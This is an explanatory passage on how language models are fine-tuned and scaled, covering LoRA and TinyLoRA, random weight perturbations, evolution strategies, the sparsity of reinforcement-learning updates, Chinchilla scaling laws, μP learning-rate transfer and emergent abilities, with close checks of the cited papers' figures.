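Suppose W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so it has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, A is 4,096 × 8 and B is 8 × 4,096, so LoRA trains 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, or 0.39% of the number in W. B computes eight weighted sums of the layer's inputs, and for each sum A adds a learned pattern to the outputs.

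LoRA's correction is the product of A and B, so there is a saddle point where both are zero, as in the two-weight network. Training therefore begins with one of them at zero and the other at random values, so that the correction starts at zero but has a nonzero gradient.

Every adapted matrix needs its own A and B. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, note that LoRA therefore trains at least 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, even at rank 1. They developed TinyLoRA to go lower:

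W′ = W + U·Σ·(v1·P1 + … + vk·Pk)·Vᵀ

The singular value decomposition of W, which gives U, Σ and V, splits the matrix into simple pieces. Each piece responds to one pattern in the inputs and produces one pattern in the outputs with a certain strength. TinyLoRA keeps only the strongest pieces, two in the main experiments. The fixed random tables P1 to Pk determine how the pieces mix, and training sets only the numbers v1 to vk. Several matrices can share the same numbers, so one trained number can be enough to adjust the whole model.

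### Thirteen trained numbers

Morris and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems. With reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each problem and received a reward for each one with a correct final result. With supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to predict worked solutions token by token.

| Trained numbers | Accuracy with reinforcement learning | Accuracy with supervised fine-tuning |
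|---|---|---|
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

The size of the improvement is uncertain because the paper gives two baselines. The text gives the model's score before fine-tuning as 76%, but the main results table gives it as 88.2% and lists 76.0% for the smaller 3B model. Tuning thirteen numbers raised the score by 15 percentage points from the first baseline but only about 3 from the second. If the second baseline is right, supervised fine-tuning made the model worse.

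Harder tests give better evidence. The next table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks, including GSM8K, after reinforcement learning on more difficult problems.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | With a tiny update | With full fine-tuning | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 32.7% | 37.1% (16 numbers) | 48.0% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 40.3% | 50.1% (13 numbers) | 55.2% | 66% |

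Tuning 196 numbers gave the 7B model 87% of the full gain. Across the Qwen2.5 family, larger models needed fewer trained numbers to come within 5% of full fine-tuning's performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that a few numbers may be enough for many tasks in models with trillions of weights, but their experiments used far smaller models.

Morris and colleagues think reinforcement learning needs to tune fewer numbers than supervised fine-tuning because it provides less information, nearly all of it relevant. If the model answers a problem four times and each answer is marked right or wrong, the marks provide at most four bits. A worked solution contains far more information, including wording that doesn't affect whether the answer is right, and supervised fine-tuning has to fit all of it. But the two methods also differ in who wrote the training text. Reinforcement learning uses the model's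 own answers, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that supervised fine-tuning on such answers might behave differently.

Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models for the same performance, and they barely improved with fewer than five. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen may have seen similar problems during pretraining. They also suggest that the model may already have the necessary knowledge and only need to change its style, for example by writing longer answers.

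### Random changes to all the weights

If useful changes are easy to find, random guessing might find some of them. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight of a pretrained model. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = probability that the changed model scores at least m points higher than the original

Gan and Isola tried 1,000 random changes on each of several Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Each change added noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight. Most changes made the smallest models worse, but the share that improved performance by at least a margin m rose steadily with model size for every m they tested.

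This is surprising because a random direction in such a large space is nearly perpendicular to any particular useful one. In the 7B model, a random change has a length of about 436, but only about 0.005 of that lies along any given direction. That 0.005 stays the same however many weights the model has. If performance depended on a single direction, half of all random changes would move the right way along it. If a change had to move the right way along ten directions at once, about one in 1,000 would succeed. Random search can therefore work in a huge space if only a few directions matter for the task and movement in the others does little harm. Gan and Isola give a similar explanation, which also fits the low intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning.

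RandOpt makes thousands of randomly changed copies of the model, keeps the 50 that score best on a small training set, and chooses each answer by a vote among them. On Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to write an arithmetic expression with a given result, RandOpt with 5,000 copies was competitive with PPO and GRPO, two common reinforcement-learning algorithms. Across several kinds of task and models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights, it mostly matched or beat them for the same amount of training computation.

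However, RandOpt runs 50 models for every question, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered only once in this comparison. When they could vote over 50 answers, they reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt was much less effective with only its single best guess. Training a single model on the 50 models' answers reduces the computation needed per question. For a 1.5-billion-weight model, this training raised accuracy on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, compared with 76.4% for the vote.

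Much of the improvement came from formatting. RandOpt reached 86.7% on GSM8K with a 3-billion-weight model, but 19.0 points of that came from problems the original model had solved but answered in a format the strict checker rejected. Another 12.3 points came from problems it had answered wrongly, and some of these corrections may be due to the vote. These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56% under the strict checker, although another table in the same paper lists its score as 79.8%. Improvements on GSM8K are therefore hard to compare unless the answer checker is the same.

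Gan and Isola also found that changes that improved one task often made others worse, so even a well-chosen change can have unintended effects.

The same pattern appeared in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, where useful random changes to the weights were common only after pretraining on varied data. After pretraining on a mixture of straight lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, random changes produced many different continuations, some of which fitted a test line well. Without pretraining, random changes hardly affected the predictions. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted the test line almost perfectly, so there was little to improve.

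Random search doesn't work for every model or behaviour. In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) tried 300 random changes to each of 18 models on GSM8K, and in 12 of the models they found improvements that carried over to new problems. They also tested nine behaviours, including answering in a given language or format. Random search failed to find three of these behaviours in any of the models tested.

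### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies also use random changes, but they combine them into a series of steps. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to all the weights of models with up to 8 billion weights. Each step tries N random changes ε1 to εN, converts their rewards to scores Z1 to ZN with an average of zero, and computes

new weights = old weights + (α/N) · [Z1·ε1 + … + ZN·εN]

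where α is the learning rate. Changes with above-average rewards pull the weights towards them, and changes with below-average rewards push the weights away. The method needs no backpropagation. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 changes per step, whereas earlier work on networks with at most a few million weights had used 10,000 or more.

Thirty changes can be enough if only a few directions affect the reward. Suppose that near the pretrained weights, the reward rises roughly linearly along one direction and is flat along all others. In suitable units, the average of the 30 weighted changes is about 1 along the useful direction, with a random error of about 0.18 along each of the others. With a billion weights, these errors combine to a length of about 5,800, so nearly all of each step is noise. But if only ten directions affect the reward, only the error along the other nine matters, and it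 is about 0.55. This error partly cancels over many steps, while the useful part adds up.

The table shows the accuracy of four models on Countdown. For GRPO, it gives the better of two settings.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
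| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Qiu and colleagues used the same hyperparameters for evolution strategies on every model, but searched for good settings for each reinforcement-learning run. The advantage of evolution strategies may be specific to this setup, though. In Gan and Isola's experiment with a different model, evolution strategies, PPO and GRPO all reached about the same accuracy on Countdown when each method's answers were combined by voting. The evidence that pretrained models are easy to improve is therefore stronger than the evidence that one search method is best.

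### How many weights does reinforcement learning change?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared published models before and after fine-tuning. It reported that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, although all of them were trainable. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

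A weight counted as unchanged if its two values differed by at most 0.00001. With a stricter tolerance, the share of unchanged weights falls sharply for some models.

| Model and training method | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 95.98% | 71.78% |
| Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.77% | 52.45% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.53% | 68.14% |

The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which larger numbers are spaced further apart. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so rounding can erase a smaller change. Below about 0.002, neighbouring values are less than 0.00001 apart, so the looser tolerance can miss changes that the format records.

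In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a tolerance that scales with each weight and detects every change in the stored value. On a partly different set of models, they found that 36% to 92% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning therefore does leave more weights unchanged, but this is a comparison of the rounded values.

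During training, the optimiser often keeps a copy of the weights in 32-bit precision. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) monitored both this copy and the rounded bfloat16 weights while training a 30-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning. Between consecutive transfers of the weights to the text-generating machines, about 99.5% of the 32-bit weights changed, but only about 0.6% of the bfloat16 weights did. Without the 32-bit copy, rounding would erase the small updates. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that they accumulate in that copy until they are large enough to change the rounded value.

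Reinforcement learning thus moves almost every weight, but most of them only slightly. Most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate. But rounding doesn't explain where the visible changes occur. They also compared five training runs that started from the same model and used different data and algorithms. In one block of the network, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two runs changed in both, compared with roughly 37% to 47% expected by chance.

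Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two training runs from the start but adjusted only the weights that had visibly changed the first time. The new models were at least as accurate as the originals and had almost the same weights. This shows that the other weights could stay frozen, but finding out which ones took a complete training run. Training even 20% of a 7-billion-weight model still means adjusting 1.4 billion weights.

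How many weights change seems to depend more on the kind of training text than on whether the method counts as reinforcement learning. When supervised fine-tuning used the model's own answers, filtered for correctness, 91.2% of the weights stayed unchanged in one experiment. When preference training used text unlike what the model would write, only about 7% stayed unchanged. If the model already gives the training answers a high probability, it doesn't have to change much.

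Most of the updates are also nearly full-rank, so they don't have LoRA's form. LoRA can still work because very different changes to the weights can produce similar behaviour. Zhu and colleagues found that the visible changes tend to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's strongest pieces, and that training only these high-contribution weights worked badly. Yet TinyLoRA, which builds every change from the two strongest pieces, works with reinforcement learning. Unrestricted training favours certain changes, but others can work too.

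### One constant vector per layer

In a transformer, each token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. Gröger and colleagues split LoRA's effect on these numbers into two parts. If z is the input to a matrix, μ its average over many examples and ΔW the LoRA correction, then

ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

The first part is the same for every example, while the second varies. On 17 tasks, mostly classification and question answering, the constant part alone kept 85% of LoRA's improvement on average, and the varying part alone kept 61%. Since these add up to more than 100%, either part can produce much of the improvement, and we can't credit it all to the constant part.

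Gröger and colleagues then trained a constant directly, using a shift adapter that adds a learned vector to the hidden state after each layer. Each layer's vector is the same for every input and token position. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 28 layers and 1,536 numbers in each hidden state, so the adapter trains 43,008 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA at rank 8.

| Method | Mean accuracy, 18 models and 17 tasks |
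|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.620 |
| Shift adapter | 0.746 |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 0.745 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.718 |

Full fine-tuning did worse than both, even though it can change every weight. It may have overfitted, or the settings may not have suited it, so the result doesn't show that a shift adapter is as good as the best possible full fine-tuning.

A constant shift can affect different inputs differently because later layers are nonlinear. Suppose a shift adds 1 to the total that enters a ReLU unit. A total of −2 becomes −1, and the output stays at 0. A total of −0.5 becomes 0.5, and the output rises from 0 to 0.5. A total of 1 becomes 2, and the output rises by 1. The shift works like a change of bias. It changes which inputs activate the unit, while the frozen weights do all the computation that depends on the input.

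### Selecting an ability or storing a new one

A common explanation for these results is that a model learns many abilities in pretraining and fine-tuning only selects among them. This would explain why random changes help pretrained models but not untrained ones, and why larger models need smaller updates. A good test is to fine-tune a model on something it can't have learned in pretraining.

Gröger and colleagues used a letter cipher and a lookup table, both with arbitrary entries. The constant part of LoRA kept 74% of the improvement on these, compared with 92% on tasks that use rules the model already knew, such as copying the input or returning its last word. A shift adapter trained directly on the cipher or the table did as well as LoRA, even though the 74% figure fits the idea that new information needs more than a constant push. A constant vector can therefore store new entries, so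 a shift adapter's success isn't enough to show that an ability was already there. Gröger and colleagues also ask whether the improvement extends to inputs outside the training set. A model can't work out missing entries of an arbitrary table, because no rule connects them to the entries it has seen.

Clearer evidence comes from Gröger and colleagues, who fine-tuned OLMo-2-7B at different stages of pretraining and tested whether it could learn to write in 42 non-Latin scripts. After 9 billion tokens of pretraining, LoRA taught it at least 40 of them, while a shift adapter taught it only 7 or 8. After 105 billion tokens, the shift adapter taught it 38 to 41. LoRA apparently had to build part of the ability at the earlier stage, and later pretraining supplied that part. Until 105 billion tokens, though, small updates could neither draw out nor add the ability to answer science questions, and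 the fine-tuned models did no better than always giving the most common answer.

The number of bits in an update sets a firm limit on what it can store. Thirteen numbers of 16 bits each have 2^208 possible settings. A random seven-digit telephone number contains about 23.3 bits, so TinyLoRA with 13 numbers can't reliably store a list of nine telephone numbers. The shift adapter, with 43,008 numbers, can store at most about 29,600 telephone numbers. The practical limit is probably lower, since small transformers stored about 3.6 bits per weight in the memorisation experiments.

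LoRA also falls short of full fine-tuning when the model has to learn a lot of new material. John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the data exceeded LoRA's capacity. Dan Biderman and colleagues found in 2024 that LoRA at common ranks learned less than full fine-tuning when they continued pretraining on billions of tokens of code or maths. LoRA also preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

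A small update can still teach a model something new if the new rule is short. For example, a parity over 30 inputs takes only 30 bits to specify, although gradient descent can't find it from scratch. So the 26-byte update in Morris and colleagues' experiment doesn't prove that the model could already do everything it did after fine-tuning. But the update was too small to store solutions to thousands of maths problems, so the information needed to solve them must have come mostly from the frozen weights. The size of the update doesn't show whether those weights contain a general method or memories of similar problems.

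## What can be predicted about a large model before it is trained?

Developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once, so they use much smaller runs to choose its size, data and hyperparameters. They can often use these runs to predict the large model's final loss to within one per cent and to find a suitable learning rate. They are much less successful at predicting whether the model can do a particular task.

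### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI showed that the loss of a language model falls as a power law when its size, its training data or the amount of computation grows. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to over 16 billion weights and proposed the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

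Here N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms are the extra loss from too few weights and the extra loss from too little training data.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published coefficients fitted the data badly. They recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a figure, and fitted the formula again:

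L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

We can use this to extrapolate to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights that Hoffmann's team trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Putting N = 7 × 10^10 and D = 1.4 × 10^12 gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

This loss is in natural-log units and equals about 2.85 bits per token. The table compares the new fit with the original fit, using the original's unrounded coefficients. Gopher is an older model trained with about as much computation as Chinchilla.

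| Model | Weights | Tokens | Loss, new fit | Loss, original fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 2.000 | 1.967 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 1.921 |
| Ten times Chinchilla's weights and tokens | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 1.806 |

Both fits predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, but their predictions differ more as the models grow. In the last row, the original fit predicts a loss below 1.817, the lower limit under the new fit.

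The fitting program stopped too early, which made the original coefficients inaccurate and made them look far more precise than they were. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that confidence intervals that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the analysis from the same figure and got an interval more than forty times as wide.

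The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between weights and data. Training takes about 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so adding 1% to N and taking 1% from D leaves that number almost unchanged. The change lowers the loss by 1% of α·A/N^α and raises it by 1% of β·B/D^β. At the best split, α·A/N^α and β·B/D^β are equal. For Chinchilla they are 0.0283 and 0.0275 in the new fit, so its ratio of 20 tokens per weight is close to optimal.

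For ten times the computation, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended a model 5.5 times larger and 1.8 times as many tokens, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommend multiplying both by about 3.2. According to Hoffmann's team, the older study used the same training length and learning-rate schedule for every model, which made shorter training look worse than it is. Many of its models also had fewer than 100 million weights. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks with a quarter of the weights, which supports Hoffmann's rule.

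Developers now often train well past 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model is cheaper to run. LLM-jp-4, for example, had about 1,200.

### How far the forecasts reach

A formula can fit its own data well and still extrapolate badly. In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to only the runs in the original data that used less computation. Its predictions were noticeably worse for runs that used 50 times as much.

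Their alternative models training as noisy gradient descent in a bowl with infinitely many directions. Some directions are steep and most are nearly flat, with curvatures that follow a power law. A network with N weights can move only along the N steepest directions. The predicted loss is the sum of the unavoidable loss, the loss in directions the network can't reach, the loss still to be removed in the others, and the loss added by noise from random batches. This model predicted losses better than the Chinchilla formula at up to 1,000 times the computation of the runs it was fitted to. It can also predict the effect of changing the batch size. The largest network in these tests had about two billion weights.

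Small runs can also be poorly chosen. Many studies give every model the same number of tokens per weight, such as D = 20N. If α and β are equal, the formula then becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^α)/N^α

and the runs reveal only the sum in brackets, not A and B separately. The exponents in the new Chinchilla fit are nearly equal, so this is a practical problem. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that it makes the fitted coefficients unstable. Varying the two quantities separately avoids this. One of the datasets in *Skaling* (2026) covers 404 combinations of model size and training length, with up to 6.4 billion weights.

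*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) points out that even with good data, uncertainty grows with distance from the small runs. If α is off by 0.02, its standard error in the new Chinchilla fit, the term A/N^α is off by about 5% for a model 10 times larger than the small ones and by about 15% for a model 1,000 times larger.

Forecasts that researchers publish before the large run are the fairest test of whether a model's loss can be predicted. One such forecast came within 0.2% of the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights and 600 billion training tokens, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model card from Marin, a project that trains language models in the open. The forecast used 1/300 of the computation of the large run. Scaling laws also work outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) forecast the losses of five particle-physics models from smaller runs,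 with an average error of 0.26% and a largest error of 0.66%.

These percentages make the forecasts look somewhat better than they are, because most of the loss is the fixed floor E. In the new Chinchilla fit, only about 11% of the loss at Marin's size lies above the floor. If the same holds for Marin's data, a 0.2% error in total loss is an error of nearly 2% in the part that training can still reduce, which is still very accurate.

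Some extrapolations are less accurate. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) fitted a law to models with 14 and 30 million weights and used it to predict the losses of models up to 20 times larger, many of them trained repeatedly on the same text. The typical error was about 8%. The paper calls this a clean transfer, but the predicted losses of Chinchilla and Gopher differ by only 1.3%, so a law with errors that large couldn't reliably predict which of two such models would be better.

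### Why the exponents are hard to derive

The coefficients and exponents come from measurements. Simon and colleagues write that no theory can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings. Candidate explanations start from the dimension of the data, the frequencies of different skills in it, or the way networks pack many features into few units. Each leads to a power law under its own assumptions, so observing a power law in the loss can't be used to choose between them. The architecture and optimiser may matter too.

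Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, derive the exponent for the amount of data from two properties of the text. One is how the correlation between two tokens falls with the distance n between them, which they model as n^(−c). The other is how fast uncertainty about the next token falls with more preceding text. With n preceding tokens, this uncertainty exceeds the value it approaches as n grows by an amount proportional to n^(−γ).

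With P training tokens, random sampling errors in the correlations are about 1/√P. A model can therefore detect a correlation only up to the distance n at which

n^(−c) = P^(−1/2), or n = P^(1/(2c))

If the model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, the excess loss is the uncertainty that remains there:

excess loss ≈ constant × P^(−γ/(2c))

On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, γ is 0.325 and c is 0.88, so the exponent is 0.185 and doubling the data cuts the excess loss by about 12%. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the exponent is 0.141 and doubling the data cuts the excess loss by about 9%. The loss curves of transformers trained on these texts mostly agreed with the predictions, as did a more detailed test in which the losses for different context lengths fell on a single curve after rescaling with γ and c.

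However, the researchers had to train a language model on the text to measure γ, because counting every possible context is infeasible, so the theory explains the exponent but doesn't predict it before any training. It covers only data-limited training and doesn't give the exponent for model size. The usable distance in the experiments was a few tens of tokens, whereas current models handle contexts of 100,000 tokens or more. The theory also assumes that models learn quickly within that distance, which probably isn't true of shallow networks and kernel methods.

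*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues nearly the opposite, that general mechanisms fix the exponents and that the data and the details of the architecture affect only the coefficients. It says one part of the loss is inversely proportional to the cube root of training time, and others to width and to depth. If width and depth grow together, the number of weights, N, grows as the cube of the width, so an error proportional to 1/width falls as N^(−1/3). The exponent of 1/3 is close to the 0.35 in the new Chinchilla fit.

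The different exponents for stories and Wikipedia articles are evidence against a single universal value, but the two theories describe slightly different quantities. Cagnetta's team trained each model on a limited dataset until more training stopped helping, while Liu and Gore consider the length of training. A fair test would measure both exponents on several kinds of text. For now, anyone who needs an exponent for a new model has to run small experiments.

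### Reusing a small model's learning rate

Those experiments give a misleading picture if the small models have good hyperparameters and the large one doesn't. Under the standard way of setting up a network, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider. A calculation for one layer shows why. Suppose a unit in a hidden layer has n inputs and computes

z = w1·h1 + … + wn·hn

Early in training, the Adam optimiser moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the size of its gradient. To raise z, it increases the weights whose inputs are positive and decreases those whose inputs are negative. Each of these changes raises z, so they add up:

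change in z = η · (|h1| + … + |hn|) = η · n · (average size of an input)

If the inputs have an average size of 1 and η is 0.001, one step changes z by 0.256 when n is 256, but by 8.2 when n is 8,192. To keep the change the same at every width, the layer needs the learning rate

η = η0/n

The width exponent is therefore −1. The starting weights have to shrink only in proportion to 1/√n, because their signs are random.

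The maximal update parameterisation (μP), which Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived in 2021, sets such rules for every layer. Weights on the network's raw inputs keep the same learning rate, because the number of inputs doesn't grow with width. The output weights start smaller than usual, which keeps wide networks in the rich regime. People can then tune η0 on a narrow network and use the same value in a wide one.

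Yang and colleagues tested this in *Tensor Programs V* (2022) on translation, language modelling and image classification. As they made transformers wider, the best learning rate fell under standard scaling but stayed nearly constant under μP. In their largest test, they tuned hyperparameters on a model with 40 million weights and used them to train a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion. It outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning used 7% as much computation as the pretraining.

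Changing the batch size requires a separate rule, which Simon and colleagues describe. With stochastic gradient descent, doubling both the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves training nearly unchanged. For adaptive optimisers such as Adam, theory suggests multiplying the learning rate by √2 instead of 2 when the batch size doubles.

The effect of depth is harder to predict. Nolan Dey and colleagues reported in 2025 that the best learning rate for transformers stays nearly constant as layers are added if each layer's contribution shrinks like 1/depth, but not if it shrinks like 1/√depth. In *Scaling with Collapse*, Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) jointly scaled width, depth, learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero during training. After a simple normalisation, the loss curves of models of different sizes coincided.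 A large run that departs from the shared curve may therefore have a problem, which developers can notice long before the run ends.

μP doesn't by itself account for longer training. Marin multiplies the learning rate by (2.5 billion/tokens)^0.3, which cuts it to about a fifth for 600 billion tokens. The project also uses a newer optimiser, a version of Adam that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix fixed. Weight decay then has nothing to do, so there is one hyperparameter fewer to transfer.

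The theory behind μP may also matter less in practice than μP's success suggests. In the calculation above, all the changes to z add up because the weights move in step with the inputs. Atli Kosson and colleagues reported in 2025 that in language models the weights do this only briefly at the start of training, and that afterward weight decay did more than μP to keep the updates comparable across widths. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory applies to infinite width and doesn't fully explain why transfer works so well at ordinary widths.

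*Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) trains a neural network to predict the loss from all the training settings, without such a theory. The network's choices for several hyperparameters at once did about as well as those of existing scaling rules.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance while larger ones did much better. They called these abilities emergent because one couldn't predict them by extrapolating from the small models. GPT-3 models, for example, got almost no simple arithmetic problems right until they had about 13 billion weights.

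Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. Its accuracy is then p^10:

| Probability of each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The improvement from 50% to 70% barely shows in the accuracy, while the one from 80% to 95% looks like a sudden leap. Schaeffer's team found that more than 92% of the apparent jumps on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred with just two all-or-nothing scoring methods. The same pattern appears in Marin's smaller models, where accuracy stays near chance although the probabilities of the correct answers improve steadily.

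The reply shows that accuracy can jump without a jump inside the model. The jump still matters to a user who needs a correct sum or a working program, because that user also judges the result as all or nothing. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump, either. When networks learn a parity of a few bits, their accuracy jumps even though each answer is a single bit, and the loss is also flat at first. That jump occurs during training rather than from one model size to the next, but it shows that smoother scoring can't always reveal progress. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some benchmarks, language models performed at chance until their pretraining loss fell below a threshold, even with continuous scores.

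Larger surveys have found mixed results. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published data and found that performance followed a simple trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites tasks on which larger models do worse, and others on which performance falls and then rises as models grow. It concludes that choosing the score carefully removes some, but not all, of this irregularity.

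The best forecasts of a model's abilities start by predicting its loss. Marin first predicts the probability of the correct answer from the amount of computation, and then uses other published models to convert that probability into accuracy. *Small-Scale Experiments* describes evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if their size, architecture and hyperparameters differ, as long as they learned from the same data. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* found the same for models trained on repeated or paraphrased text. But developers often train a large model on different data from the small one, and then the relationship between loss and ability may no longer hold.

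*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a network trained to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. Across 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for standard S-shaped curves. The method needs scores from earlier in the same training run, so it can't predict a model's accuracy before training begins.

Learning a rare ability can also change the average loss too little to notice. Suppose the ability affects one token in 10,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens by 2. The average loss then falls by 0.0002. Marin's very accurate forecast had an error of up to 0.2%, or about 0.004 for a loss near 2, which is 20 times as large as that drop.

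### A "learning mechanics"

Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and number of molecules, without tracking each molecule. In an April 2026 paper, Simon and colleagues argue that a similar theory of neural networks is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. It would predict aggregate quantities such as the loss or the sharpness from the equations of training. They compare today's scaling laws to Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers used long before Newton explained them.

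Their case rests partly on linear networks, infinitely wide networks and the edge of stability, where calculations match experiments closely. It also rests on hyperparameter transfer and on regularities that recur in very different networks. For example, Vardan Papyan and colleagues found in 2020 that when an image classifier trains long enough, the last hidden layer's outputs for each class gather around a single point, and these points are equally far apart. With ten classes, the angle between any two points, measured from their common centre, has a cosine of −1/9. Someone can calculate this without knowing the weights or seeing the images.

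Simon's team expects the theory to fail for many small or hand-built networks, and accepts this limitation to keep the theory simple for large ones. Researchers have usually hoped instead to understand small networks first and then work up to large ones.

μP and the theory of the edge of stability both led to quantitative predictions that experiments confirmed. Researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding one, but because of these successes, the long search is no longer a strong reason to think that theory must fail. Simon and colleagues answer sceptics who raise this objection by pointing out that successful deep networks are fairly recent, that many more people now work on the problem, and that major sciences usually took several decades to develop. These points explain why there is no theory yet, but they would be just as true if none were ever found, so they are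 weaker evidence than the confirmed predictions.

Theories of separate parts can be useful long before anyone has a theory of the whole, even though the networks theorists understand are far simpler than language models. For example, Li and Maddison's quadratic bowl is about as simple as a model of training can be, yet it extrapolates the loss of language models better than the usual formula. But a result from a simple model still needs testing at full size. Marin's correction for longer training and Kosson's findings about weight decay both show that μP left out something important.

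Some critics think the real unknown is the data, since a network can learn only the patterns that are there. Simon's team largely concedes the point, answering that researchers need a theory of data as well as a theory of how networks learn from it. Cagnetta's theory supports both sides, because the exponent comes from the statistics of the text, but only for networks that learn quickly enough to use them. Nobody has a comparable list of statistics for code, images or answers to maths problems, and without one, the equations of training can't be used to predict the loss on them.

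The most important objection for large models is that averages miss the behaviour people care about. Engineers who ask about the pressure of a gas want the average that the theory predicts, but people who ask about a language model usually want to know whether it can write a working program or will give dangerous advice. Simon's team replies that researchers can study networks at several levels, comparable to physics, biology and psychology. Learning mechanics would be the physics. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside trained networks, would be the biology and would connect the mechanics to a model's capabilities and goals.

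This division of work is reasonable, but it postpones explaining how the levels connect. Simon's team admits that mechanistic interpretability is still mostly qualitative, and that a quantitative theory of training couldn't by itself answer questions about meaning. So far, researchers predict abilities from loss by fitting curves to existing models, which works for some tasks but not others.

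## Does controlling the training loss control what a model does?

Gradient descent lowers a large model's loss so reliably that developers can often forecast the final value. But the loss depends only on the model's outputs for the training data. Two settings of the weights that give the same outputs on that data have the same loss, even if they make the model behave very differently on other inputs.

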